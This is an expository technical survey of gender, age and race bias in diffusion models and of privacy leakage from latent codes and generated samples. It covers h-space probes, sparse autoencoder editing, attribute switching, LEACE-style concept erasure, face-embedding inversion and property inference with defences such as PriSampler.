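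The bottleneck is narrow only spatially. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it is an 8 × 8 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, or 81,920 in total. That is five times as many as in the 64 × 64 × 4 latent that the U-Net denoises.

Zeng and colleagues used h-space to measure how strongly a model associates professions with gender. *SCALEX*, a later version of the same work, repeats their figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and adds the larger SDXL. The method records the features for a prompt such as "a doctor performing surgery in an operating room", and for versions with "male" and "female" added. It then compares cosine distances:

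Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral)

A positive Δ means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. Because features vary a good deal between time steps, the researchers used an add-on that lets the model predict the finished image in one step. They also had CLIP classify the people in images generated from the neutral prompts. Six of the ten professions show the pattern:

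| Profession | Women, SD 1.5 | Δ, SD 1.5 | Women, SDXL | Δ, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58% | −0.0003 | 60% | 0.0107 |
| Scientist | 42% | 0.0088 | 33% | 0.0172 |
| Doctor | 45% | 0.0170 | 23% | 0.0371 |
| Chef | 12% | 0.0138 | 3% | 0.0185 |
| Police officer | 10% | 0.0295 | 7% | 0.0616 |
| Pilot | 2% | 0.0470 | 0% | 0.0917 |

Across all ten professions, the correlation between Δ and the share of women is −0.86 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 in SDXL. But this distance does not always predict which of two professions has more women. In both models, Δ is smaller for chefs than for doctors, although far fewer of the chefs are women.

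Some of the "neutral" prompts also contain pronouns, such as a lawyer at "his desk" or a teacher with "her students". These pronouns probably push the distances and the images in the same direction, which would inflate the correlation. Since the prompt embedding feeds into h-space, the distances may largely reflect associations already in the text encoder.

The same method shows a link between gender and hair, even in captions that don't mention gender. A caption describing a person with a bald head and a well-groomed beard was closer to "a photo portrait of a man" by 0.20, and one describing shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closer to "a photo portrait of a woman" by 0.21.

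### Individual features for gender, age and race

Adding a vector to h-space can change many properties at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for smaller parts that they could change separately. Their method, DiffLens, begins with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the bottleneck features h as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

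s = TopK(W_enc(h − b)),  ĥ = W_dec · s + b

Each entry of s gives the strength of one pattern, and TopK sets all but the largest entries to zero. The dictionary for a model that generates celebrity portraits without prompts had 4,096 patterns, of which 32 were active at a time. The dictionary for Stable Diffusion had 5,120 patterns.

The next step finds the patterns that matter for an attribute. Shi and colleagues trained a linear classifier F to predict, say, gender from h-space. They then moved the pattern strengths gradually from a baseline s′ to their actual values s, and added up each pattern's contribution to the change in the classifier's output:

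Sᵢ = (sᵢ − s′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + a(s − s′)) / ∂sᵢ da

They summed these scores over 1,000 generated images and all time steps, and for gender kept the 30 highest-scoring patterns.

A high score shows only that a pattern helps the classifier. To test whether it affects the picture, DiffLens multiplies the pattern's strength by a constant, about 1.5 for gender and up to 5 for race, and adds the resulting difference to h. The rest of h stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

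The table shows how far the generated people were from equal proportions (zero means equal) before and after amplifying the patterns of randomly chosen groups. The portrait model's gender value of 0.226 corresponds to a split of about 66 to 34. The Stable Diffusion figures are averages over four occupations.

| Attribute | Portraits, before | Portraits, after | Stable Diffusion, before | Stable Diffusion, after |
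|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.564 | 0.046 |
| Age | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| Race | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.558 | 0.401 |

When Shi and colleagues amplified the most active patterns instead of the highest-scoring ones, gender imbalance in the portraits rose to 0.303. Applying the scores directly to the bottleneck features, without the autoencoder, reduced the imbalance to 0.072 but altered the pictures more, with a CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.86, compared with 0.95 for DiffLens.

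But a single direction sometimes worked about as well as sparse patterns, or better. An older method by Kwon and colleagues, which adds one learned vector to h-space, did practically as well as DiffLens on gender in the portraits (0.003, with the same similarity to the originals) and better on race (0.317). Guidance toward chosen proportions in h-space left more gender imbalance (0.048). DiffLens was more clearly ahead on age, and on gender in Stable Diffusion, where the single vector still left an imbalance of 0.408.

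Shi and colleagues found that one of the gender patterns was for short hair and another for moustaches, so amplifying "male" partly changes content that correlates with being male. A pattern for heads turned to the side affected both gender and age, perhaps because such poses are common in pictures of older men. Edits to race often changed the hairstyle too, and strong edits reduced image quality. The patterns are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04, but this doesn't guarantee that each represents only one property.

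### When the attribute is fixed

The classifiers that Shi and colleagues trained on h-space became more accurate as denoising approached the clean image. Gender may still be fixed earlier, because an early layout can make a masculine face likely well before a classifier can detect one.

*Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work that divides sampling into three stages. The model first sets coarse properties such as outlines and colour tones, then fills in the content, and finally removes the remaining noise. The first stage ends at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.01, when the noisy image contains the clean one at a tenth of its full strength.

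Their method, attribute switching, starts with one condition, such as "man", and changes it to another, such as "woman", partway through. The later steps must then add details for a woman to a layout that began as a man's. To choose the switching step τ, Choi and colleagues measure how differently the two conditions s₀ and s₁ push the image at each step:

Dₜ = g(t)² · [∇ log pₜ(xₜ | s₀) − ∇ log pₜ(xₜ | s₁)]

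The factor g(t) comes from the noise schedule. The method picks the τ that makes the sum of Dₜ before the switch as close as possible to the sum after it. If the two sums were equal, an image switched from s₀ to s₁ would receive the same total push as one switched from s₁ to s₀, and the two groups should look alike. The search needs only one batch of samples and no further training.

In practice the balance is approximate, because Dₜ has a component for every pixel and a single τ usually cannot balance them all. The search also measures Dₜ along an ordinary sampling path, but the image leaves that path after the switch.

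For a model trained on FairFace, a collection of labelled face photographs, with "black" and "white" as the two conditions, the search gave τ = 640 out of 1,000, so the model used one condition for the first 360 steps and the other for the remaining 640. The switch came near the end of the coarse stage. Choi and colleagues labelled each finished image with its second condition, trained a classifier on these images and tested it on real photographs. Its error rate, averaged over the two groups, was 54.8%, compared with 8.5% after training on ordinary generated images. A classifier trained on real photographs misclassified 50.7% of the switched images, up from 15.1%.

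These error rates measure whether an image matches its label, not whether a viewer can see the person's race. The classifier trained on real photographs assigned 63% of the images from one labelled group and 61% of those from the other to the same race. Its answers were therefore almost independent of the labels, but the faces may still have looked clearly black or white. Switching can make the label uninformative while leaving the person's race visible in the image.

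Results on CelebA suggest that the early steps have more influence. Choi and colleagues compared sets of images using FID, which is lower for more similar sets. Images that began as "not male" and switched to "male" had an FID of 8.5 from the women's photographs and 58.5 from the men's, compared with 7.0 and 66.0 for ordinary generated women. Images that switched from "male" to "not male" were likewise much closer to the men's photographs than to the women's.

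If the first condition dominates this strongly, most images labelled by the second should have the wrong label, and a classifier trained on them should score well below 50%. In another CelebA test, with a model conditioned on both sex and smiling, such a classifier predicted sex correctly 55.7% of the time, compared with 93.0% for one trained on ordinary generated images. The two tests therefore give inconsistent results on how thoroughly switching mixes the groups. Accuracy for smiling hardly changed (88.1% compared with 88.4%), so the switch preserved this part of the content.

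Different signs of gender also seem to become fixed at different times. In Stable Diffusion, switching the condition partway through generation produced women with moustaches and a man in a pink dress. Hair and clothing remained from the first condition, while the face followed the second. In pairs of pictures that share their starting noise, switching at a noisier step changed more of the picture. *Strike a POSE* (2026) also uses such pairs to audit how models depict men and women.

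### Models without a bottleneck

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are flow models, which learn a smooth path from noise to image, and they use a transformer instead of a U-Net. A transformer lacks the U-Net's narrow middle layer, or bottleneck, so it has no h-space. *SCALEX* depends on that bottleneck, and Shi and colleagues also leave transformers to future work. Park, Singh and colleagues tested their full method on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, but they used it to remove objects and painting styles, not gender.

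There is therefore little evidence about sensitive attributes in these models, and most of it concerns the prompt stage. Sambandham and Schön's steering experiments show that changing the prompt embedding can change gender and race in the picture, but they don't locate either attribute inside the transformer. The order in which properties become fixed is more likely to be the same as in U-Nets, because heavy noise hides fine details in both kinds of model. The switching experiments did not test this on flow models.

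Even the prompt stage is only partly explored. FLUX receives one overall vector from CLIP and a separate vector for each word or word fragment from a second encoder, T5. Sambandham and Schön changed only the CLIP vector. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, their gender vectors produced almost equal numbers of male and female mechanics, but only about 8% of the flight attendants belonged to the less common gender. The unchanged T5 vectors may still have biased the images towards the more common one.

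## What a shared latent code reveals about a person

Suppose several hospitals want to develop a test for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and one of them shares latent codes of its chest X-rays instead of the images. Some of the X-rays show a chest tube, which means the patient has had invasive treatment, and the hospital doesn't intend to disclose this. But another participant may know from its own records which of its patients in the collection had a tube. It can then train a probe on their codes and apply it to the other patients' codes. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study this example of attribute inference, which means predicting one person's sensitive attribute from a code or an output.

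If the encoder is public, the attacker doesn't need any labelled codes from the hospital. They can encode labelled scans from elsewhere, train a probe on the resulting codes and apply it to the hospital's codes. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tests this version of the attack.

### Turning codes back into images

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a probe either. If the recipient can decode a code into the original image, the code reveals everything that the image does. This follows from the data processing inequality, which says that processing a variable cannot increase its information about something else. The encoder computes the code z from the image x without seeing the attribute s, so

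I(z; s) ≤ I(x; s)

If a decoder recovers the image from the code, the inequality also holds with the code as the input and the image as the output:

I(x; s) ≤ I(z; s)

The two quantities must therefore be equal. A diffusion autoencoder comes very close to this case if someone shares both its semantic code and its noise code. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) describes an improved version that reconstructs CelebA portraits with a structural similarity of 0.998 to the originals.

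A code can leak an attribute even if the decoder can't recover the image perfectly. If the decoder turns the code z into a rough picture x̂, then I(x̂; s) ≤ I(z; s), so the code reveals at least as much about the person's sex s as the picture does. The semantic code alone decodes into a portrait that differs from the original mainly in fine details, and these differences rarely hide the person's apparent sex. The recipient can infer it by looking at the portrait or running an ordinary image classifier on it.

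Diffusion models can also decode codes from other networks. A face-recognition system stores an embedding of each enrolled person, a vector that it compares with the embedding of a new photograph. Han, Li and Denzler (2026) started with IPA-FaceID, a diffusion model that draws portraits from the embeddings of one recognition system, in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*. They trained a small network to translate another system's embeddings into this format by minimising the squared error between the translated embedding and the correct one for the same photograph. An attacker needs only public photographs and a way to query the target system.

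Han and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs of people who were not in the training data, and used four other recognition systems to check whether the generated portraits showed the right person. For two ordinary target systems, the average success rates were 77.2% and 83.7%. For four systems designed to protect privacy, they ranged from 67.6% to 84.4%. Without the translation step, no average exceeded 7.5%. The protected systems resisted the attack little better because most of them hide the photograph from the recognition system but don't protect the embedding.

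In this experiment, a recognition network produces the code and the diffusion model decodes it, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a diffusion model's own codes leak. A match also doesn't guarantee that every attribute in the portrait is correct. The model has to draw a person of some age even if the embedding leaves the age uncertain. Its random noise cannot add information about the person, so it may draw an age that is common in its training data.

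*Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes Arc2Face, which generates a face directly from an embedding produced by the widely used ArcFace system, without translating the embedding first.

A code can reveal a sensitive attribute even if it is impossible to invert. Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, argues that compressed codes are irreversibly anonymous because nobody can reconstruct the input from them. But a single bit that records a patient's sex reveals the sex completely, even though nobody can reconstruct the input from it.

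### What probes find and what they miss

In 2021, Preechakul and colleagues used linear classifiers to predict attributes from the semantic code of a diffusion autoencoder, testing them on 30% of the 30,000 CelebA-HQ portraits. The AUROC was 1.00 after rounding for the label "male", 0.98 for grey hair, 0.96 for pale skin and 0.94 for "young". A linear classifier, one of the simplest possible attackers, can therefore infer apparent sex from the code almost perfectly, even though the autoencoder was trained without any labels.

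The brain MRI study by Bajar and colleagues found more variation. They tested five encoders, none of them a diffusion model, on two collections of repeated scans from 150 and 69 people. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, predicted each person's recorded sex from the codes. No one's scans appeared in both the training and test data. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for women and men. Guessing would give 0.5. The table also shows how often a code's closest match among the other scans came from the same person.

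| Encoder | Sex, 150 people | Sex, 69 people | Same person, 150 people | Same person, 69 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 0.68 | 0.69 | 92% | 99% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 0.70 | 0.78 | 66% | 97% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 0.91 | 0.95 | 58% | 97% |
| DINO-ViT | 0.79 | 0.87 | 82% | 97% |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.86 | 0.89 | 14% | 78% |

A code can be hard to link to a person and still reveal the person's sex. In the larger collection, SAM-Med3D's codes were by far the hardest to link, but they revealed sex better than the codes of three other encoders. DINO-ViT was trained only on everyday photographs, yet its codes revealed both sex and identity. The low values for AnatCL are weak evidence of safety because they come from a single type of classifier on small collections.

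A probe can miss information that is in the code. Suppose one coordinate of a code is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so a linear probe fitted by logistic regression gives everyone the same score. A classifier that uses the coordinate's absolute value identifies everyone's sex correctly.

The improved diffusion autoencoder may show a mild form of this effect. In its first training phase, the decoder receives pure noise, so all its information about the image must come from the semantic code. When random noise replaced the noise code, the structural similarity of its reconstructions was 0.870, up from 0.819 with the original training method, which suggests that the semantic code held more of the image. But the average AUROC of linear probes over CelebA's 40 attributes fell slightly, from 0.926 to 0.920.

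### Guessing from the task label

A successful probe may owe part of its success to imputation, which needs only the task label and not the code. He and colleagues separate this from conditional leakage, what the code reveals beyond the label. For a binary task label y and a binary attribute s, they measure the association by

β = p(y = 1 | s = 1) − p(y = 1 | s = 0)

The best AUROC for the attribute from the task label alone is then

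AUROC_imp = 1/2 + |β|/2

If 70% of the women and 30% of the men in a collection have a disease, then β = 0.4. If we draw one woman and one man at random and guess that the woman is the one with the disease, we are right in 49% of pairs, where only the woman is ill, and wrong in 9%, where only the man is. The remaining 42% are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

He and colleagues prove that if the code reveals nothing beyond the task label, no attack can exceed this ceiling, even if the attacker has both the code and the label. A score above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage. The code may still leak when the score is below the ceiling.

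Take 1,000 women and 1,000 men with the disease rates above, and a code that consists of a single bit:

| | Women | Women with code 1 | Men | Men with code 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 700 | 420 (60%) | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Without the disease | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 210 (30%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 1,000 | 450 (45%) |

The code predicts the disease with an AUROC of 0.71. It is independent of sex, because 45% of the women and 45% of the men have code 1. Any attack that infers sex from the code alone therefore has an AUROC of 0.50, below the ceiling of 0.70.

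But someone who also knows the diagnosis can learn more from the code. Women make up 70% of ill patients but 82% of those with code 0. They make up 30% of healthy patients but 12.5% of those with code 1. Within each group, the code predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.60. The code and the diagnosis together reach 0.74, which exceeds the ceiling.

The measure that detects this leak is the conditional AUROC. It compares women only with men who have the same task label:

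AUROC_cond = v₁ · AUROC(s | y = 1) + v₀ · AUROC(s | y = 0)

The weights v₁ and v₀ are the shares of these woman–man pairs that fall in each group. In the example both are one half, so the conditional AUROC is 0.60.

No one seems to have published a conditional AUROC for a diffusion model's codes, but the ordinary AUROC for predicting sex from the semantic code is high enough to give a lower bound. A rounded value of 1.00 means that the probe misorders at most 0.5% of woman–man pairs. If a task label split the portraits in the same proportions as the disease in the example, 42% of the pairs would have matching labels. Even if all the errors fell among these pairs, the conditional AUROC would be at least 1 − 0.005/0.42, or 0.988. Imputation could then explain almost none of the probe's success.

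### Linear erasure

A data holder can try to remove the attribute from finished codes before sharing them. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the standard method for linear erasure. It applies the same fixed transformation to every code:

r(z) = z − K^½ · P · K^(−½) · (z − μ)

Here μ is the average code and K is the covariance matrix of the codes. Multiplying by K^(−½) rescales the codes so that they vary equally in every direction. P projects onto the one direction in the rescaled space along which the two groups' averages differ. Multiplying by K^½ reverses the rescaling, and the subtraction removes the resulting component from the code.

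After LEACE transforms the codes, both groups have the same average code in the data used to fit the transformation. No linear classifier can then predict the attribute on these data with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, provided the loss is convex, as in logistic regression. LEACE changes the codes least, in squared distance, of all linear transformations with a constant offset that achieve this. The guarantee holds only approximately for new data because their group averages differ slightly.

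The earlier example with hair and sex shows what the guarantee leaves out. In it, the sex coordinate is 1 for women and −1 for men, and 80% of the women but only 10% of the men have long hair. LEACE sets the sex coordinate to 0 for everyone and subtracts 0.7 times its old value from the hair coordinate:

| | Hair coordinate before | Hair coordinate after |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haired women | 1 | 0.3 |
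| Short-haired women | −1 | −1.7 |
| Long-haired men | 1 | 1.7 |
| Short-haired men | −1 | −0.3 |

After LEACE, women and men both average −0.1 on the hair coordinate. But among long-haired people, every woman has the value 0.3 and every man has 1.7. LEACE has moved the information about sex into this coordinate, so anyone who knows a person's hair length can use it to work out their sex. A nonlinear classifier can do this without knowing the hair length, because each of the four combinations of sex and hair length has its own value.

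The code has also become less useful. The codes for long-haired women and short-haired men used to be 2 units apart and are now 0.6 apart. With some noise, a linear hair classifier would often confuse the two groups.

### Why the two guarantees conflict

This conflict doesn't depend on the details of LEACE. He and colleagues prove that if the task label and the attribute are associated, no code that keeps a linear task signal can meet the linear guarantee both for the whole population and within each task group. The proof needs only averages. Take any linear score computed from the code and suppose that it meets the conditional guarantee, so that women and men with the same task label have the same average score. Call this average g₁ for people with the disease and g₀ for people without it. The overall averages for women and men then differ by

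β · (g₁ − g₀)

The population-wide guarantee requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score has the same average for ill and healthy patients and loses its linear task signal.

A stronger eraser cannot resolve the conflict. A similar proof applies to nonlinear scores if the whole code is independent of the attribute, as in the one-bit example. Any such code that still carries information about a task label associated with the attribute must leak the attribute conditionally. When β is zero, a code that meets the conditional guarantee also meets the population-wide one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

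### Tests on portraits and chest X-rays

He and colleagues measured conditional leakage with four general-purpose image encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. None is a diffusion model. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, but this test used CLIP's image encoder. They formed 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA's labels, with one attribute to predict and one to hide. They fitted LEACE on some people, trained the attackers on others and tested them on a third group. Each attack used logistic regression, which is linear, or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

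On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, as the mathematics requires. On new people, linear attacks without the task label averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, but neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. The conditional AUROC was also in that higher range. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the conditional leakage, measured as AUROC in excess of 0.5.

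Most of this failure comes from nonlinear information rather than from the conflict between the guarantees. The pairs are mostly weakly associated, and a linear attacker who knew the task label reached only 0.58 on CLIP's codes. Many of the hidden attributes, such as high cheekbones or a pointy nose, are not sensitive in themselves. The percentages are good evidence that erasure against linear probes doesn't stop neural networks from recovering hidden attributes, but weaker evidence about any particular sensitive attribute.

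The chest X-rays are a realistic case with a strong association between chest tubes and pneumothorax. The 19,237 images come from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Of the 1,423 images with a chest tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the rest. This gives a β of 0.77 and an imputation ceiling of 0.886. The table shows AUROCs for codes from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. It also includes TC-LEACE, a variant that He and colleagues designed to erase the attribute within each task group.

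| | Original codes | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, from the code alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack on the code alone scored 0.804, below the ceiling. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it still reached 0.771, so about 73% of the conditional leakage remained. A hospital that compared only the 0.804 score with the ceiling would wrongly conclude that the codes revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

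LEACE also made the linear classifier much worse at diagnosis, especially for patients who had received treatment. In the original codes, a pneumothorax with a chest tube was easier to detect than one without, probably because the classifier relied on the tube. After LEACE, the pneumothorax with a tube was harder to detect. The neural network lost little accuracy because it could still use nonlinear information about the disease.

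Another defence, post-hoc orthogonalisation, made the leak worse. It uses each patient's actual tube status and subtracts the average difference between treated and untreated patients. This raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO's codes, and from 0.803 to 0.946 on those of another medical encoder. The average difference includes signs of pneumothorax, because most treated patients have one. Subtracting it from treated patients' codes makes them differ from the codes of untreated patients with the same diagnosis.

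### Erasing within each task group

TC-LEACE has the same formula as LEACE but a different projection:

r_TC(z) = z − K^½ · P_C · K^(−½) · (z − μ)

P_C removes up to two directions in the rescaled space, one for each task group. Each direction connects the averages of the two attribute groups among people with the same task label. The data holder needs both labels to fit the transformation, but can then apply it to new codes without knowing either label.

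In the hair example, TC-LEACE leaves the hair coordinate unchanged. It replaces the sex coordinate with the average for people with the same hair length, which is 0.78 for long hair and −0.64 for short hair. The new code reveals a person's hair length, but nothing about their sex beyond what hair length implies. The recipient can still guess sex from hair length, so TC-LEACE is suitable only if the data holder accepts that.

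On the chest X-rays, TC-LEACE reduced the loss in linear diagnosis from 0.176 to 0.042, while the conditional AUROC was about the same as with LEACE. The attack that used only the code scored higher against TC-LEACE, at 0.857, because TC-LEACE keeps the permitted association. An audit that ignored the diagnosis would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as leakier.

TC-LEACE's main weakness is that, like LEACE, it doesn't stop nonlinear attackers. It also needs enough people in every combination of task label and attribute. Only 170 X-rays show a chest tube without a pneumothorax, and each fit had about 100 of them to estimate a direction in a 768-number code. Because of this shortage, linear attackers did slightly better against TC-LEACE than against LEACE. When He and colleagues fitted the transformation on the codes they were releasing, the linear attack fell to chance within both diagnosis groups after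 TC-LEACE (0.50 and 0.48) but not after LEACE (0.56 and 0.53).

The advantage also depends on a strong association. Among the third of the CelebA pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear loss that LEACE caused by confusing people from different attribute groups. Among the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement failed the significance test the researchers had fixed in advance.

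### Hiding attributes in face-recognition codes

Nonlinear erasure is possible, but it reduces accuracy. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) worked with ArcFace embeddings, which come from a recognition network, not a diffusion model. A neural network predicted gender from the original embeddings with a balanced accuracy of 95.8%. After LEACE, the neural network reached 96.0%, while a linear classifier did no better than chance.

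TEMPER replaces each embedding with a shorter one. It starts from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Training then adjusts this transformation to make an auxiliary classifier's predictions of the attribute as uncertain as possible. Making every embedding identical would also achieve this, so another term in the loss keeps the similarity between two photographs of the same person close to its original value.

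To measure how much sensitive information remained, Öztürk and colleagues froze the transformation, trained four types of attacker, and reported the most successful. The separate attackers matter because the auxiliary classifier can underestimate the leakage. In one variant of TEMPER, it predicted gender with at most 51.8% accuracy, while a newly trained attacker reached at least 62.2%.

The original embeddings recognised 97.6% of matching pairs at a threshold that accepts one in a thousand non-matching pairs. With TEMPER, this fell to 82.4% when gender leakage was at most 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best earlier method recognised 76.7% at the same level of leakage. However, much of the protection comes from shortening the embedding. Keeping only the 22 leading principal components, which requires no gender labels, reduced gender leakage to 58.4%, with 82.3% of matching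 pairs recognised.

The result for ethnicity is less certain. TEMPER reduced leakage to at most 27.5%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four groups, and still recognised 79.6% of matching pairs. But the attackers had trained on a different face collection from the one used for testing. When they trained on other people from the test collection, leakage exceeded 27.5% in every ethnicity setting the researchers tried, and in one it rose from 36.2% to 53.4%.

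No method of this kind can protect a person if the attacker already has a labelled photograph of them. If the embedding reliably identifies the person, the attacker can match it to the photograph and copy the label. Öztürk and colleagues therefore measured leakage only for people outside the attacker's training data.

Removing an attribute from one code may also leave it in another. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, found this in a language model that summarises clinical notes. They trained the model so that the vector for the last word fragment of the input revealed little about the patient's recorded race, and probes predicting race from that vector fell toward chance. The average of the vectors for all the fragments still revealed considerably more.

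A diffusion autoencoder encodes a photograph as both a semantic code and a noise code. Erasing sex from the semantic code doesn't change a noise code already computed from the original photograph. It is an open question whether that noise code would reveal the person's sex. A data holder who shares both codes would have to test them together, because the decoder combines them.

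## What generated samples reveal about the training data

Even if a data holder keeps every latent code private and releases only generated samples, those samples can leak information about the training data. Taken together, they can reveal what share of the training data has some property, and a single sample can show a recognisable person from the training data.

### Estimating a proportion

Property inference means estimating the share of a model's training data that has some property, for example the share of men. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (2021) introduced these attacks for generative adversarial networks, and Hu and Pang (2023), in *PriSampler*, carried them over to diffusion models. Their attacker sees only generated samples and knows neither the type of model nor the sampler. For images, the attack has three steps:

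1. Collect m generated images.
2. Use a classifier to decide whether each image shows the property.
3. Divide the number of positive answers by m.

Hu and Pang trained the classifier on labelled CelebA photographs outside the diffusion models' training data. Generated tables need no classifier because they already have a column for sex.

For tabular data, the researchers trained a diffusion model called TabDDPM on census, bank and patient records. For faces, they trained twenty models of four types on sets of CelebA portraits in which men made up 10% to 50% of the images. The table shows some of the results, including the most and least accurate for each kind of data.

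| Training data | Property | True share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Male | 67.05% | 67.43% |
| Census | Black | 9.64% | 8.88% |
| Census | Divorced | 13.61% | 13.72% |
| Bank | Male | 54.47% | 56.16% |
| Patients | Smoker | 8.84% | 7.84% |
| Faces, best case | Male | 10% | 10.0% |
| Faces, worst case | Male | 30% | 23.2% |

The error ranged from 0.11 to 1.69 percentage points across twelve properties in the tables, and from 0 to 6.8 points for the share of men in the face sets.

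Some of the error on faces is due to chance. Each estimate for the slowest of three samplers came from only 500 images, which would give an average error of about 1.5 points even with a perfect model and classifier. The actual average was 2.2 points. There was also a systematic error with the two faster samplers, where estimates from one type of model were always too low, by about 3 to 5.5 points. The same classifier was accurate to about 2 points on images from another type of model, so the first type probably generated too few men. An attacker who knew of this tendency could correct for it.

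The attack also worked on public models that other researchers had trained on a different face collection, with errors of at most 4 points. Hu and Pang had no labels for that collection, so they also used their classifier to estimate the true shares. When they attacked ten snapshots of one model taken during training, the estimates generally became more accurate as the images improved.

### Why separating the factors does not help

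The last result follows from the training objective. A model that fits its data perfectly generates men as often as they occur in the data, so counting the men in enough samples reveals their share of the training data. This holds even if the model separates its factors perfectly. Suppose one coordinate sets the sex and nothing else, and 30% of the training images show men. To reproduce the data, the model must set this coordinate to "male" in 30% of its samples.

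In the experiments, the estimates were more accurate for tables than for faces, even though sex has its own column in a table and so is never entangled with other properties.

People disagree about how harmful this is. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because it reveals information about a dataset rather than about any particular person. The paper makes an exception for federated learning, in which many participants train a model together and one participant's data may describe only one or a few people.

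The argument holds for large, mixed collections, but federated learning is not the only exception. If someone knows that a neighbour's scan is in a training set and infers that 97% of the patients in it have a certain disease, they can conclude that the neighbour very probably has it too. The share can also be a business secret, such as the proportion of a bank's customers with low credit scores, which indicates the bank's risk.

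Knowing an attribute's share of the training data may also help with other attacks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, studied an attack that infers attributes from a classifier's internal codes. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 89.4% when the attacker used the inferred shares to balance the attack's training examples. This experiment used image classifiers and pictures of objects and animals, so it is only indirect evidence about diffusion models and people.

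The same procedure has a legitimate use. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* points out that an auditor can use it to check whether a model's training data include enough people of each gender. A defence that hides the proportions from attackers also prevents the auditor from checking them this way.

### Sampling to a chosen proportion

Hu and Pang's defence, PriSampler, changes the proportions during sampling and needs no retraining. It first generates ordinary images and saves the noisy image xₜ from one intermediate step of each. The classifier labels the finished images, and a linear support vector machine then finds the hyperplane that best separates the noisy images of future men from those of future women. Its normal vector h serves as a direction for sex. During later sampling, PriSampler moves each noisy image along this direction and lets denoising continue:

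xₜ′ = xₜ + α · h

Half of the images get a positive α and become men, and the other half get a negative α and become women. The attacker then finds about 50% men, whatever the proportion in the training data. For a property with k values, the target proportion for each value is 1/k.

On faces, the share of men differed from 50% by less than 0.8 points on average, and by at most 1.75 points for models whose training data were only 10% male. But the images got worse. For one model trained on 30% men, FID against the training images rose from 25.6 to 40.0. The change in the share of men explains little of this, because FID also rose from 29.0 to 49.6 for a model whose training data were already half male. Moving the noisy images along h must itself reduce their quality or variety.

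To protect both sex and age, PriSampler uses the projection used in h-space editing to make the age direction perpendicular to the sex direction. It shifts each image along the sex direction, then along the projected age direction. Hu and Pang tested this on two types of model. Of the training images, 30% showed men and 79.4% showed young people, and the target was 50% for both.

| Model and sampler | Men | Young people |
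|---|---|---|
| DDPM, random sampling | 51.0% | 57.4% |
| VPSDE, random sampling | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| DDPM, deterministic sampling | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| VPSDE, deterministic sampling | 52.7% | 52.3% |

When PriSampler protected both sex and age in the images, the average error was 3.6 points with random sampling and 2.0 with deterministic sampling, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 when it protected only sex. Hu and Pang suggest that sex and age are entangled in the images, so that no hyperplane separates one without affecting the other. In the bank records, PriSampler balanced sex and country almost exactly.

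A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the original directions both have length 1 and that the one for "young" points partly away from "male", with an inner product of −0.3. Making an image more masculine by one unit then lowers its youth score by 0.3. The projected age direction raises or lowers that score by only 0.91 per unit, because projection has removed part of it. The total changes are:

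| Target | Change in youth score |
|---|---|
| Young woman | +0.3 + 0.91 = +1.21 |
| Old woman | +0.3 − 0.91 = −0.61 |
| Young man | −0.3 + 0.91 = +0.61 |
| Old man | −0.3 − 0.91 = −1.21 |

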